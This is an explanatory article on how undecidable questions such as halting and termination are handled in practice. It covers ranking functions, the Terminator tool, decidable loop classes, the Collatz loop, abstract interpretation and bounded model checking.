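# How formally undecidable problems are solved in practice

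## What does undecidability rule out?

An undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions for which no single algorithm gives the right answer every time. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a computer can carry out. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops when it runs on a given input. Logicians proved the first results of this kind in the 1930s. Much of what programmers want to know about their software is also undecidable, yet compilers, bug finders and provers answer such questions every day. Undecidability rules out only an algorithm that is right in every case, so these tools can still answer many cases correctly.

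Each particular question in a class is an instance. For example, "Does this sorting program stop on the list 3, 1, 2?" is an instance of the halting problem. A class is decidable if one algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable because there are only finitely many possible divisors to try. A class is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" instance but may run forever on a "no" instance. The halting problem is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. A program that is still running after a year might yet stop, so we can't answer "no" just because we have waited a long time.

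Some endless runs are easy to recognise. A program that returns to exactly the same state, with the same memory contents at the same instruction, will loop forever, and an observer can detect the repetition. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, locate the difficulty in programs that run forever without repeating a state, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for something that may not exist.

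### The diagonal argument

The usual proof takes a supposed decider for the halting problem and constructs a program on which it fails. Suppose someone offers a program D that reads the text of any program p together with any input x. D always stops, and it prints "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p does not. The text of a program is only a string of characters, so it can serve as input to another program or even to the program itself. Now write a program Q that works as follows:

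1. Q reads the text of a program p.
2. Q runs D to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
3. If D returns "yes", Q enters an endless loop.
4. If D returns "no", Q stops at once.

Suppose Q then runs on its own text. If D returns "yes" for this case, Q loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If D returns "no", Q stops, so "no" was wrong. D has no other possible answer, so it fails on this instance. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every possible decider.

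Q contains a complete copy of D, so nobody can write Q before D exists. A programmer could repair D by adding a line that prints the right answer for Q. The repaired decider, D′, handles Q correctly, but it is a different program, and the same method yields a new program Q′, which contains D′ and which D′ gets wrong. The proof therefore shows that every decider gets some instance wrong, but not that every decider gets the same instance wrong.

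A person may be able to tell easily whether Q halts when run on itself, even when D cannot. Suppose D can also answer "unknown", and Q stops on that answer too. Suppose also that D always finishes and that its "yes" and "no" are always right. D cannot return "yes" for Q running on Q, because Q would then loop, and it cannot return "no", because Q would then stop. So D returns "unknown" and Q stops. A person who knows these facts about D can work out that Q halts, and anyone can confirm this by running Q.

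Textbooks commonly credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this self-referential argument there. Turing's machines are designed to run forever, printing the binary digits of a number. Turing asked whether a given machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many digits. If an algorithm could recognise the circle-free machines, it could list them all, and a new machine could then work out the nth digit of the nth machine on the list and print the opposite digit. The new machine would be circle-free, so it would appear on the list, say in place k, but then its kth digit would have to be the opposite of itself. From this Turing derived that no algorithm can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. This is essentially the halting problem, since any program can be made to print a special symbol just before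 it stops.

Stephen Kleene published the self-referential version in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book brought the phrase "halting problem" into print. Strachey's *An impossible program* (1965), a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gave a very short proof for programs in CPL, an ancestor of C. The blogger egdaylight recounts that several readers wrote in to disagree.

### Other properties, and all inputs at once

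Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result beyond halting. It shows that every property of what a program computes is undecidable, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The property must concern only which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover "the program contains an if-statement", which concerns the text and can be checked with a simple search. It also doesn't cover "the program stops within a thousand steps", because two programs with identical outputs can differ in speed. Running the program for a thousand steps decides that question.

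The proof turns a decider for a property, such as "prints 0 for every input", into a decider for halting. To learn whether program p halts on input x, we write a new program that ignores its input, runs p on x, discards the result and then prints 0. If p halts on x, the new program prints 0 for every input. If p runs forever, the new program never prints anything. Applying the decider to the new program would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible. Much the same construction works for other properties, such as whether a program ever gives a negative result or always gives the same output as some other program.

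Programmers usually care about more than one input. Termination, the property that a program stops on every input, is harder than halting on a single one. It is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no algorithm can confirm every program that terminates. Suppose one could. For any program p and input x, we can write a program S that takes a number n and runs p on x for n steps. If p has stopped by then, S enters an endless loop, and otherwise S stops. S therefore terminates on every input exactly when p never stops on x, so the supposed algorithm would confirm every case of a program running forever. Simulation already confirms every case of halting, so running the two side by side would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

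Failure to terminate is not semi-decidable either. A program that ignores its input and runs p on x fails to terminate exactly when p runs forever on x, and no algorithm can confirm all such cases. So no number of test runs can prove termination. A proof needs an argument that covers all inputs together, such as one showing that some quantity falls at every step of a loop and cannot fall forever.

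### A class and its instances

*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes two meanings of "undecidable". A single statement is undecidable if a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A family of questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every member correctly. Turing's result concerns the second meaning, which applies only to families, though people often call a single hard question undecidable, as in "whether this program halts is undecidable".

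In the second sense, no single instance can be undecidable. Any particular program either halts on its input or does not, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is a correct algorithm for that instance. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) relies on the same observation for families whose members all share one answer. The argument also extends to any finite list of instances. For example, ten instances have 1,024 possible tables of answers, and a program that reads from the right table decides all ten.

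In a practical sense this is a trick, since somebody still has to find out which of the two programs is correct. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how hard that can be. Consider a program G that checks the even numbers in order, starting at 4. For each number, G looks for two primes that add up to it. If G finds a pair, it moves on to the next even number. If no pair works, it prints the number and stops. G therefore halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Either "print yes" or "print no" correctly answers whether G halts, but nobody has proved which. Euler wrote to Goldbach that same year that the conjecture was certainly true, but that he could not prove it.

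Programs much like G exist. *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes one that checked every even number up to 10^13 in 1,577 seconds on a machine with two graphics processors. Each number takes little work. In a sample of a million even numbers starting at 10^12, the program tried about 15 primes on average before it found a pair that added up to the number. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi hold the record, having checked up to 4 × 10^18. These checks show that G does not stop before that point. A counterexample would have settled whether G ever stops, but checking more numbers without finding one cannot.

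Llorente-Saguer's program differs from G only in storing numbers in 64 bits, so it cannot go beyond about 1.84 × 10^19 and must eventually stop. Every physical computer has finite memory, so one could in principle decide whether a program on it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so this could take longer than anyone can wait.

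A proof can settle such an instance without running the program to its end. A version of G that looks for an odd number greater than 5 that is not the sum of three primes also runs through ever larger numbers without repeating itself, but it is known never to halt, because Harald Helfgott proved the three-prime version of the conjecture. The two-prime version was still open in early December 2026. According to 新智元's *中国网友集结AI军团，正式挑战哥德巴赫猜想！进度条已过半* (2026), a Chinese news report, volunteers are attacking it with AI agents and had assembled about 2,500 machine-checked lemmas, or auxiliary results, by 30 November. Although its headline puts the progress bar past the halfway mark, the report says that the lemmas do not amount to half a proof and that success depends on an idea that gets past the central obstacle. The undecidability of the halting problem gives no reason to think that such an idea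 does not exist.

### What a tool can give up

The theorem rules out a tool that accepts every program, always stops, always gives a definite answer and is always right. Anyone building a real tool has to drop one of these requirements, and which one depends on what the tool is for.

One option is to restrict the inputs. If a language allows only loops whose number of rounds is set before the loop begins, and no other way of repeating instructions, then every program in it stops, so nobody needs to check whether one does. However, programmers cannot write some computations in such a language. Another option is to accept some wrong answers. The designers of a bug finder, for example, can choose whether to let it warn about errors that can never happen or miss some that can.

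A tool is sound if its definite answers are always right, even if it sometimes returns "unknown" or runs out of time. For example, a tool that returns "halts" for every program without loops or recursion (procedures that call themselves) and "unknown" for every other program is sound, but it is nearly useless because it returns "unknown" even for a loop that counts down from ten. A method is complete for a given answer if it finds that answer whenever it is correct. Simulation is complete for "halts" because every halting program stops after a finite number of steps, and the simulation will eventually reach the last one.

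Finally, a tool can rely on help from a person, who often supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of a loop. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and then adds 2 to x on each round of an endless loop. The statement "x is even" is a loop invariant, and it proves that x never equals 7, even though no one can check every round individually. Finding a useful invariant can take insight, but it is often routine to check that the invariant holds at the start and that one round of the loop preserves it.

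Tools commonly use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for that check. This is a program that tries to find values that satisfy a logical formula about numbers, arrays and other data, or to prove that none exist. For example, if x and y are whole numbers with x > 3, y > 0 and x + y = 5, a solver can return x = 4 and y = 1. If y must be greater than 1, it can report that no solution exists. For the invariant above, the tool has the solver look for an even x such that x + 2 is odd. There is none, so every round preserves the invariant.

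The values x = 4 and y = 1 are a witness, which is evidence for an answer that a separate, simpler program can check. The checker only has to substitute the values and add. For a program that halts, the number of steps it takes is a witness, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and confirm that it stops. A user who has a witness doesn't need to trust the complicated program that found it.

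The classical termination problem is to determine, in finite time, whether a program will always finish or could run forever. In "Proving Program Termination" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2011), Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko argued for allowing "unknown" as a third answer, while keeping the time limit and the demand for correctness. They acknowledged that a tool could solve this new problem by always returning "unknown", so the challenge is to make that answer rare enough for the tool to be useful. They thought many people had confused being unable to prove termination in every case with being unable to prove it in any case. By 2011, tools had already proved termination for moderately sized industrial programs such as Windows device drivers.

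Vardi (2011), then the journal's editor-in-chief, responded in an editorial that called on computer scientists to give up their "unsolvability phobia". Vardi reported that Terminator, a tool built on the method, had found subtle termination errors in Microsoft's software. The theorem of Church and Turing rules out only a method that always stops with a definite, correct answer, so a method that may return "unknown" can stop on every input. Vardi overlooked this in writing that the method cannot be guaranteed to stop because such a guarantee would contradict the theorem.

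Vardi also suggested that the tools succeed because most real programs that terminate do so for simple reasons, since programmers hardly ever think of deep ones. The editorial gives no measurements to support this, and it concerns programs that people intended to terminate. Outside that group, a program's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. The Collatz problem, which Vardi mentions as an exception, is whether a loop of a few lines always stops. The loop halves a number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and repeats until it reaches 1.

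## How can a tool prove that a program always stops?

To prove that a loop always stops, a tool usually looks for a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every round and cannot fall forever. For a loop that subtracts 1 from x while x is above 0, x itself is a ranking function. A ranking function assigns a value to every state of the program, meaning the current values of its variables, and each step must lead to a state with a smaller value.

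The values must come from a well-founded order, which is an order with no infinite descending sequences. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, … are well-founded because a countdown from n has at most n steps. The integers and the positive fractions are not, because the sequences 0, −1, −2, … and 1, 1/2, 1/4, … descend forever. Turing used ranking functions in the late 1940s, and Robert Floyd popularised them in 1967.

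*Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) points out that every terminating program has a ranking function. If the program takes no input while it runs, the number of steps remaining is such a function. But this doesn't help prove termination, because proving that the number is always finite is the same as proving that the program stops. Tools therefore search a restricted class of functions that they can check. If the search fails, the program may still terminate, with a ranking function outside that class.

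### Linear ranking functions

The simplest useful class is the linear functions, such as f(x, y) = ax + by + c, where a, b and c are constants the tool must choose. Whenever the loop starts another round, f must be at least 0, and the round must lower it by at least 1.

Suppose a loop sets x to x − y as long as x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. If x′ is the value of x after a round, then every round satisfies x′ = x − y and y ≥ 1. Adding these gives x′ ≤ x − 1, so f(x, y) = x is a ranking function. By Farkas' lemma, we can derive any linear inequality that follows from a list of others in this way, provided that the list has a common solution. We multiply members of the list by non-negative numbers, add them up and perhaps weaken the constant.

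A tool can therefore treat the multipliers as unknowns, together with a, b and c. The conditions on all these unknowns are linear, so the tool can pass them to a linear-programming solver, which either finds suitable values or shows that there are none. *A Complete Method for the Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2004) gives a version of this method for loops without branches. It runs in polynomial time and, if the variables range over the rational numbers, finds a linear ranking function whenever one exists. Ben-Amram recounts in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* that other researchers had found the same reduction earlier. Sohn and Van Gelder used it for logic programs in 1991, and Feautrier used it to schedule parallel computations.

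The search is harder when the variables are whole numbers. Take a loop that sets y to y − 2x + 1 as long as y ≤ x and x + y ≥ 1. If x and y both start at 1/2, y never changes and the loop never stops. If they are whole numbers, the loop always stops. The two conditions imply that x is at least 1/2, so a whole-number x must be at least 1, and x + y falls by at least 1 on every round. A tool has to round 1/2 up to 1 in this way to prove that the loop stops. Ben-Amram and colleagues report that deciding whether a whole-number loop has a linear ranking function is coNP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

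### A loop with two phases

Some very short loops stop on every input but have no linear ranking function. This is one of them, with x and y as whole numbers of any size:

    while x > 0:
        x := x − y
        y := y + 1

If y starts below zero, x grows at first, because subtracting a negative number increases it. From x = 3 and y = −2, the loop stops after six steps:

| Steps done | x | y | −y |
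|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop to show the limits of linear functions, since it has no linear ranking function. Suppose f(x, y) = ax + by + c were one. Each round changes x to x − y and y to y + 1, so f falls by ay − b. This amount must be positive for every y, since the loop can start with any y. If a is not 0, a large enough positive or negative y makes ay − b negative. So a must be 0, and b must be negative for f to fall. But then f is by + c, which drops below 0 once y is large enough, even though x may still be positive and the loop still running.

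The pair (−y, x) does prove termination, as a two-phase ranking function. As long as y ≤ 0, −y is at least 0 and falls by 1 every round, so after finitely many rounds it becomes negative, and it stays negative. From then on y is at least 1, so every round lowers x by at least 1 until the loop stops. In the table, the first phase covers three steps and the second takes x from 6 down to 0. More generally, a multiphase ranking function is a list of functions in which each takes over when the ones before it have become negative for good.

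Brockschmidt, Cook and Fuhs (2013), in *Better Termination Proving through Cooperation*, consider the same loop with y set to 1 at the start. The function x is now enough to prove termination, provided the tool also finds the loop invariant y > 0, which it needs to show that x decreases. But little would lead a tool to that particular invariant unless it were already trying x as a candidate. One solution is to leave the coefficients of both the function and the invariant unknown and solve for them simultaneously. Ben-Amram and colleagues do this for a nearly identical loop and obtain the function x and the invariant y ≥ 1 together. The constraints then contain products of unknowns, so linear programming no longer suffices and solving them may take exponential time.

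### Lexicographic functions

A tool can also combine several quantities by comparing them like words in a dictionary. In this lexicographic order, (2, 900) comes before (3, 0) because 2 is less than 3, and the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. The order is well-founded for fixed-length lists of natural numbers because the first number can fall only finitely often, and once it stops falling, the second can fall only finitely often, and so on.

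Li and colleagues give a lexicographic function for the loop above. Its first part is 1 − y while y ≤ 0 and 0 afterwards, and its second part is x. Rounds with y ≤ 0 lower the first part, so it doesn't matter that x may rise. Later rounds leave the first part at 0 and lower x.

Gasarch (2011), in *Proving Programs Terminate using Well Orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices*, has an example in which the program's user makes choices. The program has four numbers w, x, y and z and runs while all of them are positive. On each round the user picks one of three actions:

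- Lower w by 1 and replace x with any larger number.
- Lower x by 1 and replace y with any larger number.
- Lower y by 1 and replace z with any larger number.

The list (w, x, y) decreases lexicographically on every round, so the program stops whatever the user does. No ranking function that returns a single natural number can prove this. If its value at the start were a million, the program could run for at most a million rounds, but a user who begins with w = 2 can lower w once, set x to two million and then keep lowering x for more than a million rounds.

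### Transition invariants and Ramsey's theorem

A lexicographic proof requires the right quantities in the right order. It is often easier to find several quantities separately and show that at least one of them falls in each round, but checking single rounds then doesn't prove that the program stops. Suppose a user chooses in each round whether the program lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, or does the reverse. Every round lowers either x or y, but a user who alternates between the two choices can keep the program running forever.

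The solution is to compare states any number of rounds apart. In Gasarch's program, w is lower after any series of consecutive rounds in which the user picks the first action at least once, because nothing raises w. If the user picks the second action but never the first, x is lower. If the user picks only the third, y is lower. The statement "w, x or y has fallen" therefore holds between any earlier state and any later one. A statement that holds between all such pairs is a transition invariant.

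Ramsey's theorem turns this into a proof of termination. Suppose the program ran forever, and number its states 1, 2, 3 and so on. Colour each pair of numbers with the name of a variable that fell between the two states. Because there are finitely many colours, the infinite version of Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite set of numbers in which every pair has the same colour. If that colour is w, w falls from each of these states to the next. This is impossible because w is a whole number and the program stops once w reaches 0. The same argument rules out x and y.

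The method works for any finite collection of ranking functions, which need no ordering. For the two-phase loop, the transition invariant is "−y was at least 0 and has fallen, or x was positive and has fallen". The hard part for the tool is now checking the argument rather than finding it, since the check must cover stretches of execution of every length.

### The Terminator algorithm

*Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) describes how Microsoft's Terminator builds a transition invariant piece by piece, alternating between two components. A safety checker tests whether the current pieces cover every stretch of execution that returns to the same point in the program. If they don't, the checker produces an uncovered path, and a ranking-function finder tries to show that this path cannot repeat forever.

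For example, one small program runs while x and y are both positive. On each round, the user chooses action A, which lowers x by 1 and raises y by 1, or action B, which lowers y by 1.

1. Terminator starts with no pieces at all. The checker returns a path that performs A once. The finder returns x, since A lowers x and the loop needs x to be positive. Terminator adds the piece "x has fallen".
2. The checker returns a path that performs B once, which leaves x unchanged. The finder returns y, and Terminator adds "or y has fallen".
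3. The checker finds no uncovered path. Any stretch that contains A lowers x, and any stretch of B alone lowers y. Terminator reports that the program terminates.

The function 2x + y alone would also prove this, but the finder did not have to compute it because it only had to analyze one path at a time. Each path is a loop without branches, which is the case that Podelski and Rybalchenko's method handles.

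Terminator carries out the check by rewriting the program. The new code may save a copy of the variables on any round, and on later rounds it compares the saved values with the current ones. If neither x nor y has fallen, the code jumps to an error. The safety checker must prove that no execution reaches the error, whichever round the copy comes from. This problem is also undecidable, so the checker may fail or keep running without an answer.

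The finder can also fail. On the two-phase loop, it would receive the whole loop body as the path and find no linear ranking function, so Terminator would report a possible failure to terminate even though a suitable transition invariant exists.

Cook and colleagues ran Terminator on the 23 standard Windows device drivers that Microsoft used to test its driver-checking software. Device drivers are the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. Each driver had about 1,000 to 35,000 lines of code and 5 to 10 routines that must always return to their caller. Terminator had to find termination arguments for 672 program points. It reported 73 problems, of which Windows developers confirmed 8 as real bugs. The other 65 were false alarms. It reported no problems in seven of the drivers.

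One of the confirmed bugs was in a driver for serial ports. A loop requested data from another driver, added the number of bytes received to a counter, and stopped when the counter reached the requested length. If the other driver reported success but delivered zero bytes, the counter did not change and the loop could run forever. Terminator showed this with a path of 2,531 steps.

Most of the false alarms came from loops that walk through a linked list, a chain of records that each point to the next. The number of records still to visit falls with each pass, but no variable holds that number, so the finder could not detect the decrease. Other false alarms arose because Terminator only approximated operations on individual bits. Better models of lists and bits could remove these alarms, so undecidability didn't cause them.

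Terminator took between 5 seconds and 158,746 seconds (about 44 hours) per driver, and spent nearly all of that time in the safety checker. Size was only part of the cause, since one driver of 5,500 lines took 34 hours. Brockschmidt and colleagues later made the two components share more information. Once their tool has shown that a program step can occur only finitely often, it removes that step from the part of the program that still needs a termination argument. They report that their tool runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones.

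### Recursive functions and rewriting

Functional programs repeat work through recursion instead of loops. The size-change method, which Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram published in 2001, records how each recursive call changes the sizes of the arguments. For example, Ackermann's function takes two natural numbers, x and y. Each recursive call either lowers x and allows y to take any value, or keeps x the same and lowers y. An endless chain of calls could lower x only finitely many times, because x never rises and cannot go below zero. After the last call that lowers x, every call would have to lower y, which also cannot go on forever, so the function always stops.

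The tool automates this with a table for each call. For every pair of an old and a new argument, the table records whether the new one is certainly smaller, certainly no larger, or neither. The tool combines tables to describe longer sequences of calls until no new tables appear, which must happen because there are only finitely many ways to fill in a table. It then checks each table that stays the same when combined with itself. If every such table shows some argument becoming smaller than its own earlier value, the program terminates.

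Size-change analysis always finishes because it ignores many details of a program, including the conditions under which calls are made. *Integrating Static Analysis and General-Purpose Theorem Proving for Termination Analysis* (Manolios and Vroon, 2006) gives the example of a function that calls itself with x + 1 if x is negative and with x − 1 if x is positive, and stops at 0. Without the conditions, the analysis has to allow for calls that alternate between adding and subtracting 1. Manolios and Vroon used a theorem prover to rule out such impossible sequences before running the analysis. They tested their program on 84 functions for which users of the ACL2 proof system had had to supply a ranking function or a hint, and it proved termination for 60 of them without help.

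A related method applies to term rewriting, in which a program is a set of rules for replacing expressions. One rule for division might replace div(x + 1, y + 1) with 1 + div(x − y, y + 1). The expression can get longer, so its length can't serve as a ranking function. Thomas Arts and Jürgen Giesl's dependency pairs, from 2000, isolate the function calls that could keep the program running. Each pair consists of the left side of a rule and one function call from its right side. Here, one pair leads from div(x + 1, y + 1) to div(x − y, y + 1), leaving out the "1 +".

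Endless rewriting would require an endless chain of such calls, each leading to the next. So the tool looks for a well-founded order in which no pair leads to a larger call and at least one leads to a smaller call. Evaluating an argument such as x − y must not make it larger in this order either. Any pair that leads to a smaller call can occur only finitely often in a chain, so the tool deletes it and looks for a new order for the rest. If no pairs remain, the program terminates. In the division example, the first argument falls from x + 1 to x − y, which is at most x. Brockschmidt and colleagues took their idea of removing finished steps from this method. The termination prover AProVE combines dependency pairs with size-change analysis.

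### Proving that a program runs forever

Failing to find a ranking function does not prove that a program runs forever. To prove that it does, a tool can look for a recurrent set of states. The program must be able to reach at least one state in this set, and from every state in it, the program must be able to take a step that stays in the set.

If we delete the line y := y + 1 from the two-phase loop, the states with x > 0 and y ≤ 0 form a recurrent set. The loop condition x > 0 holds in all of them, subtracting y cannot make x smaller, and y never changes. If y is −1, x grows forever and the program never repeats a state, but the recurrent set still shows that it never stops. Proving this by finding a repeated state is the special case in which the recurrent set is a finite cycle.

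Tools can search for recurrent sets much as they search for ranking functions, by writing down inequalities with unknown coefficients. A path that Terminator's finder cannot handle is a natural place to look, since finding a recurrent set there would confirm that a possible bug is real. Both kinds of search can fail on the same program, and no tool can avoid this for every program because neither termination nor non-termination is semi-decidable.

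### Which loops are decidable?

For some classes of loops, an algorithm can always correctly decide whether a loop stops on every input. The most important class is loops without branches whose condition is a list of linear inequalities and whose body applies one fixed linear update, possibly adding constants. The two-phase loop belongs to this class. Ashish Tiwari proved in 2004 that termination on every input is decidable for the class when the variables are real numbers. Mark Braverman proved it for rational numbers in 2006, and Hosseini, Ouaknine and Worrell proved it for integers in 2019.

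These algorithms work out what the update does in the long run instead of looking for ranking functions. Take the loop that replaces x with 1 − 2x as long as x ≥ 0. Each round multiplies the difference between x and 1/3 by −2, so x moves to the other side of 1/3 and twice as far away. If x starts at exactly 1/3, it never changes and the loop runs forever. From any other starting value, x eventually falls below 0 and the loop stops. The loop therefore terminates for all integers but not for all rational numbers. With more variables, the factor −2 is replaced by the eigenvalues of the update, which are the factors by which it stretches certain directions.

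The same analysis covers loops for which the usual ranking functions don't work. One example doubles x and triples y as long as both are at least 1 and x ≥ y. It has no linear ranking function, but the ratio x/y shrinks by a third with each iteration, so x eventually falls below y.

Small changes to the class make the question open or undecidable:

| Loop | Does it stop on every input? |
|---|---|
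| One linear update, linear conditions | Decidable |
| Update described by linear inequalities, two variables | Decidable |
| Update described by linear inequalities, any number of variables | Open |
| Two linear updates on integers, chosen by the sign of one variable | Undecidable |
| One linear update on integers, polynomial conditions | Undecidable |

*The 2-Dimensional Constraint Loop Problem is Decidable* (2024) proves the two-variable result, and *Termination of Linear Programs with Nonlinear Constraints* (Xia and Zhang, 2009) proves the result about polynomial conditions. Ben-Amram and colleagues explain that two updates are enough for undecidability because a loop with two updates can imitate a two-counter machine, which can carry out any computation.

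No one yet knows whether an algorithm can decide if a loop with a single linear update stops from one given starting point. Halting on one input is usually easier to decide than halting on all inputs, but for these loops it is harder. A given start may be a borderline case that the long-run analysis cannot settle. Such cases don't prevent an answer to the question about all inputs, because whenever a borderline start exists, some other start certainly makes the loop run forever. The question about one start includes the Positivity Problem, which asks whether every term of a sequence is positive when each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier ones. Number theorists have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, and the solved cases are enough to settle integer loops with up to four variables.

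### A loop that defeats all these methods

The Collatz loop has only one variable, x, which it replaces with x/2 or 3x + 1 until x reaches 1. Starting from 27, x climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. A linear function of x that falls when x halves must rise when x triples, so the loop has no linear ranking function. The same conflict rules out multiphase and lexicographic ranking functions made from linear functions of x. The loop also lies outside the decidable class, because it has two updates and chooses between them according to whether x is even.

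Terminator's approach fails on a path that triples an odd number, adds 1 and then halves the result. This replaces x with (3x + 1)/2, which is larger, so the finder cannot produce a linear ranking function. Yet the path cannot repeat forever. From 7, for example, it leads to 11, 17 and then 26, which is even. In general, each repetition removes one factor of 2 from x + 1, so the number of these factors is a ranking function for this path. A tool that could find such functions would still have to handle endless other patterns of tripling and halving, and nobody has found a finite collection of ranking functions that provably covers them all. Nobody has found a recurrent set either, which would disprove the conjecture.

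The Collatz conjecture was still open in late November 2026 (Evans 2026, *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*). ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, lists a partial result from September by Lech Mazur, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language. It shows that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, but a termination proof would have to cover every starting number.

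## How do code analysers find errors without running the program?

A static analyser examines a program's text and reports errors that could occur when it runs, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Unlike a test run, which covers one input, it tries to cover all possible inputs together. Whether a program can ever divide by zero is undecidable, just as halting is, so no analyser can give the right answer for every program.

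### Computing with intervals

One way to cover all inputs is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser computes with a coarse description of all the values the variables could have, rather than with particular values. The description must include every state that can occur, though it may also include some that never do. If no state in the description causes an error, the program is free of errors.

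One simple method is to give each variable an interval that contains all its possible values. If x lies in [0, 10] and y lies in [2, 3], then x + y lies in [2, 13]. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains the results of both.

Loops are harder. Consider this one:

    i := 0
    while i < 100:
        i := i + 1

The analyser needs an interval for i at the top of the loop that contains 0 and every value that a round can produce from it. Such an interval is a loop invariant. The analyser could start with [0, 0] and keep adding the result of one more round, which gives [0, 1], [0, 2] and eventually [0, 100], where nothing new appears. But this takes 100 passes, and for a loop that counts forever it would never end. The Cousots' solution is widening, which pushes a bound that is still moving all the way to infinity:

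1. The analyser starts with [0, 0].
2. One round turns 0 into 1, so the interval grows to [0, 1]. The upper bound has risen, so widening replaces it with infinity, giving [0, ∞).
3. The analyser checks this guess. Only values below 100 enter the loop, so a round turns [0, 99] into [1, 100]. Together with the starting value, this makes [0, 100], which lies inside [0, ∞). The guess is therefore a loop invariant.
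4. The analyser now adopts the smaller interval [0, 100] and checks it in the same way. It is also an invariant. This step is called narrowing.
5. The loop ends only when i is at least 100, and the only such value in [0, 100] is 100. So i = 100 at the exit.

Without narrowing, the analyser could prove only that i is at least 100. Widening always finishes because each bound can be set to infinity only once.

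Narrowing cannot always recover the precision that widening loses. Suppose x starts at 0 and each round of an endless loop replaces it with 0.9x + 35. x approaches 350 but never exceeds it. Widening gives [0, ∞), and another round leaves the upper bound at infinity, so narrowing cannot lower it. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, solve this by raising the bound to the next number on a finite list instead of to infinity. Once the bound reaches 1,000, for example, a round produces at most 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 = 935, so [0, 1000] is an invariant.

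### Where false alarms come from

A false alarm is a warning about an error that cannot happen. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* has an example much like this one, in which x is a whole number that is never negative:

    b := (x = 0)
    if not b:
        y := 1 / x

The division is safe because b is false only when x is not 0. But intervals describe b and x separately, so they cannot express this connection. Even when b is false, the interval for x starts at 0, so the analyser warns about a division by zero.

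An analyser can avoid this alarm by storing one interval for x when b is true and another when b is false. The first is [0, 0] and the second starts at 1. But each additional true-or-false variable can double the number of cases. Blanchet and colleagues found that groups of up to 36 such variables made their analyser far too slow, so they allowed at most three per group.

Describing the relations between variables with arbitrary linear inequalities can take exponential time. Blanchet and colleagues instead used octagons, which allow only inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c and take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables. This was still too slow for the whole program, so they applied octagons to small groups of about four variables.

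### Bounded model checking

A different approach is to look for a run that ends in an error. Baier, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0*, give a small faulty program, in which n and x can start with any values:

    y := n − x
    while x > y:
        x := x − 1
        y := y + 1
        if x < y: error

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced bounded model checking, which translates all runs up to a chosen number of rounds into a logical formula. For one round, the formula requires that y = n − x, x > y and x − 1 < y + 1. An SMT solver can return the starting values n = 3 and x = 2, which make y start at 1. These values are called a witness because they trigger the error: after one round, x is 1 and y is 2.

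If the solver finds no solution, there is no error within the bound, but there might be one beyond it. The tool can also use the solver to check whether any run could continue past the bound, a check called an unwinding assertion. If none can, the result covers every run. *CBMC* (2023) shows this for a binary search whose loop needs at most six rounds. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) applies it to code for the encryption standard ML-KEM, where the loops go through a fixed list of 256 coefficients.

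Longer loops are a problem for bounded model checking. Suppose we change the test in the program above to "if x + y ≠ n: error". The program never reaches this error, because each round lowers x and raises y by the same amount. But with 32-bit numbers the loop can run for more than two billion rounds, and bounded model checking would have to unroll them all to prove that the error never happens.

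### k-induction

k-induction can prove this in one step. The solver looks for k consecutive rounds without an error followed by a round with one, starting from any values, including values that the program never reaches. If there is no such sequence, and bounded model checking has found no error in the first k rounds, then no error ever occurs, since the first one would need k error-free rounds before it. For the loop above, k = 1 is enough. If x + y = n after one round, it is still true after the next.

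A larger k sometimes helps. Suppose a program starts with a = 1 and b = 2 and swaps them every round, and we want to prove that a is always positive. With k = 1, the solver can choose a = 1 and b = −5, and the next swap makes a negative. With k = 2, a has to be positive in two consecutive rounds, which means both numbers are positive, so a stays positive.

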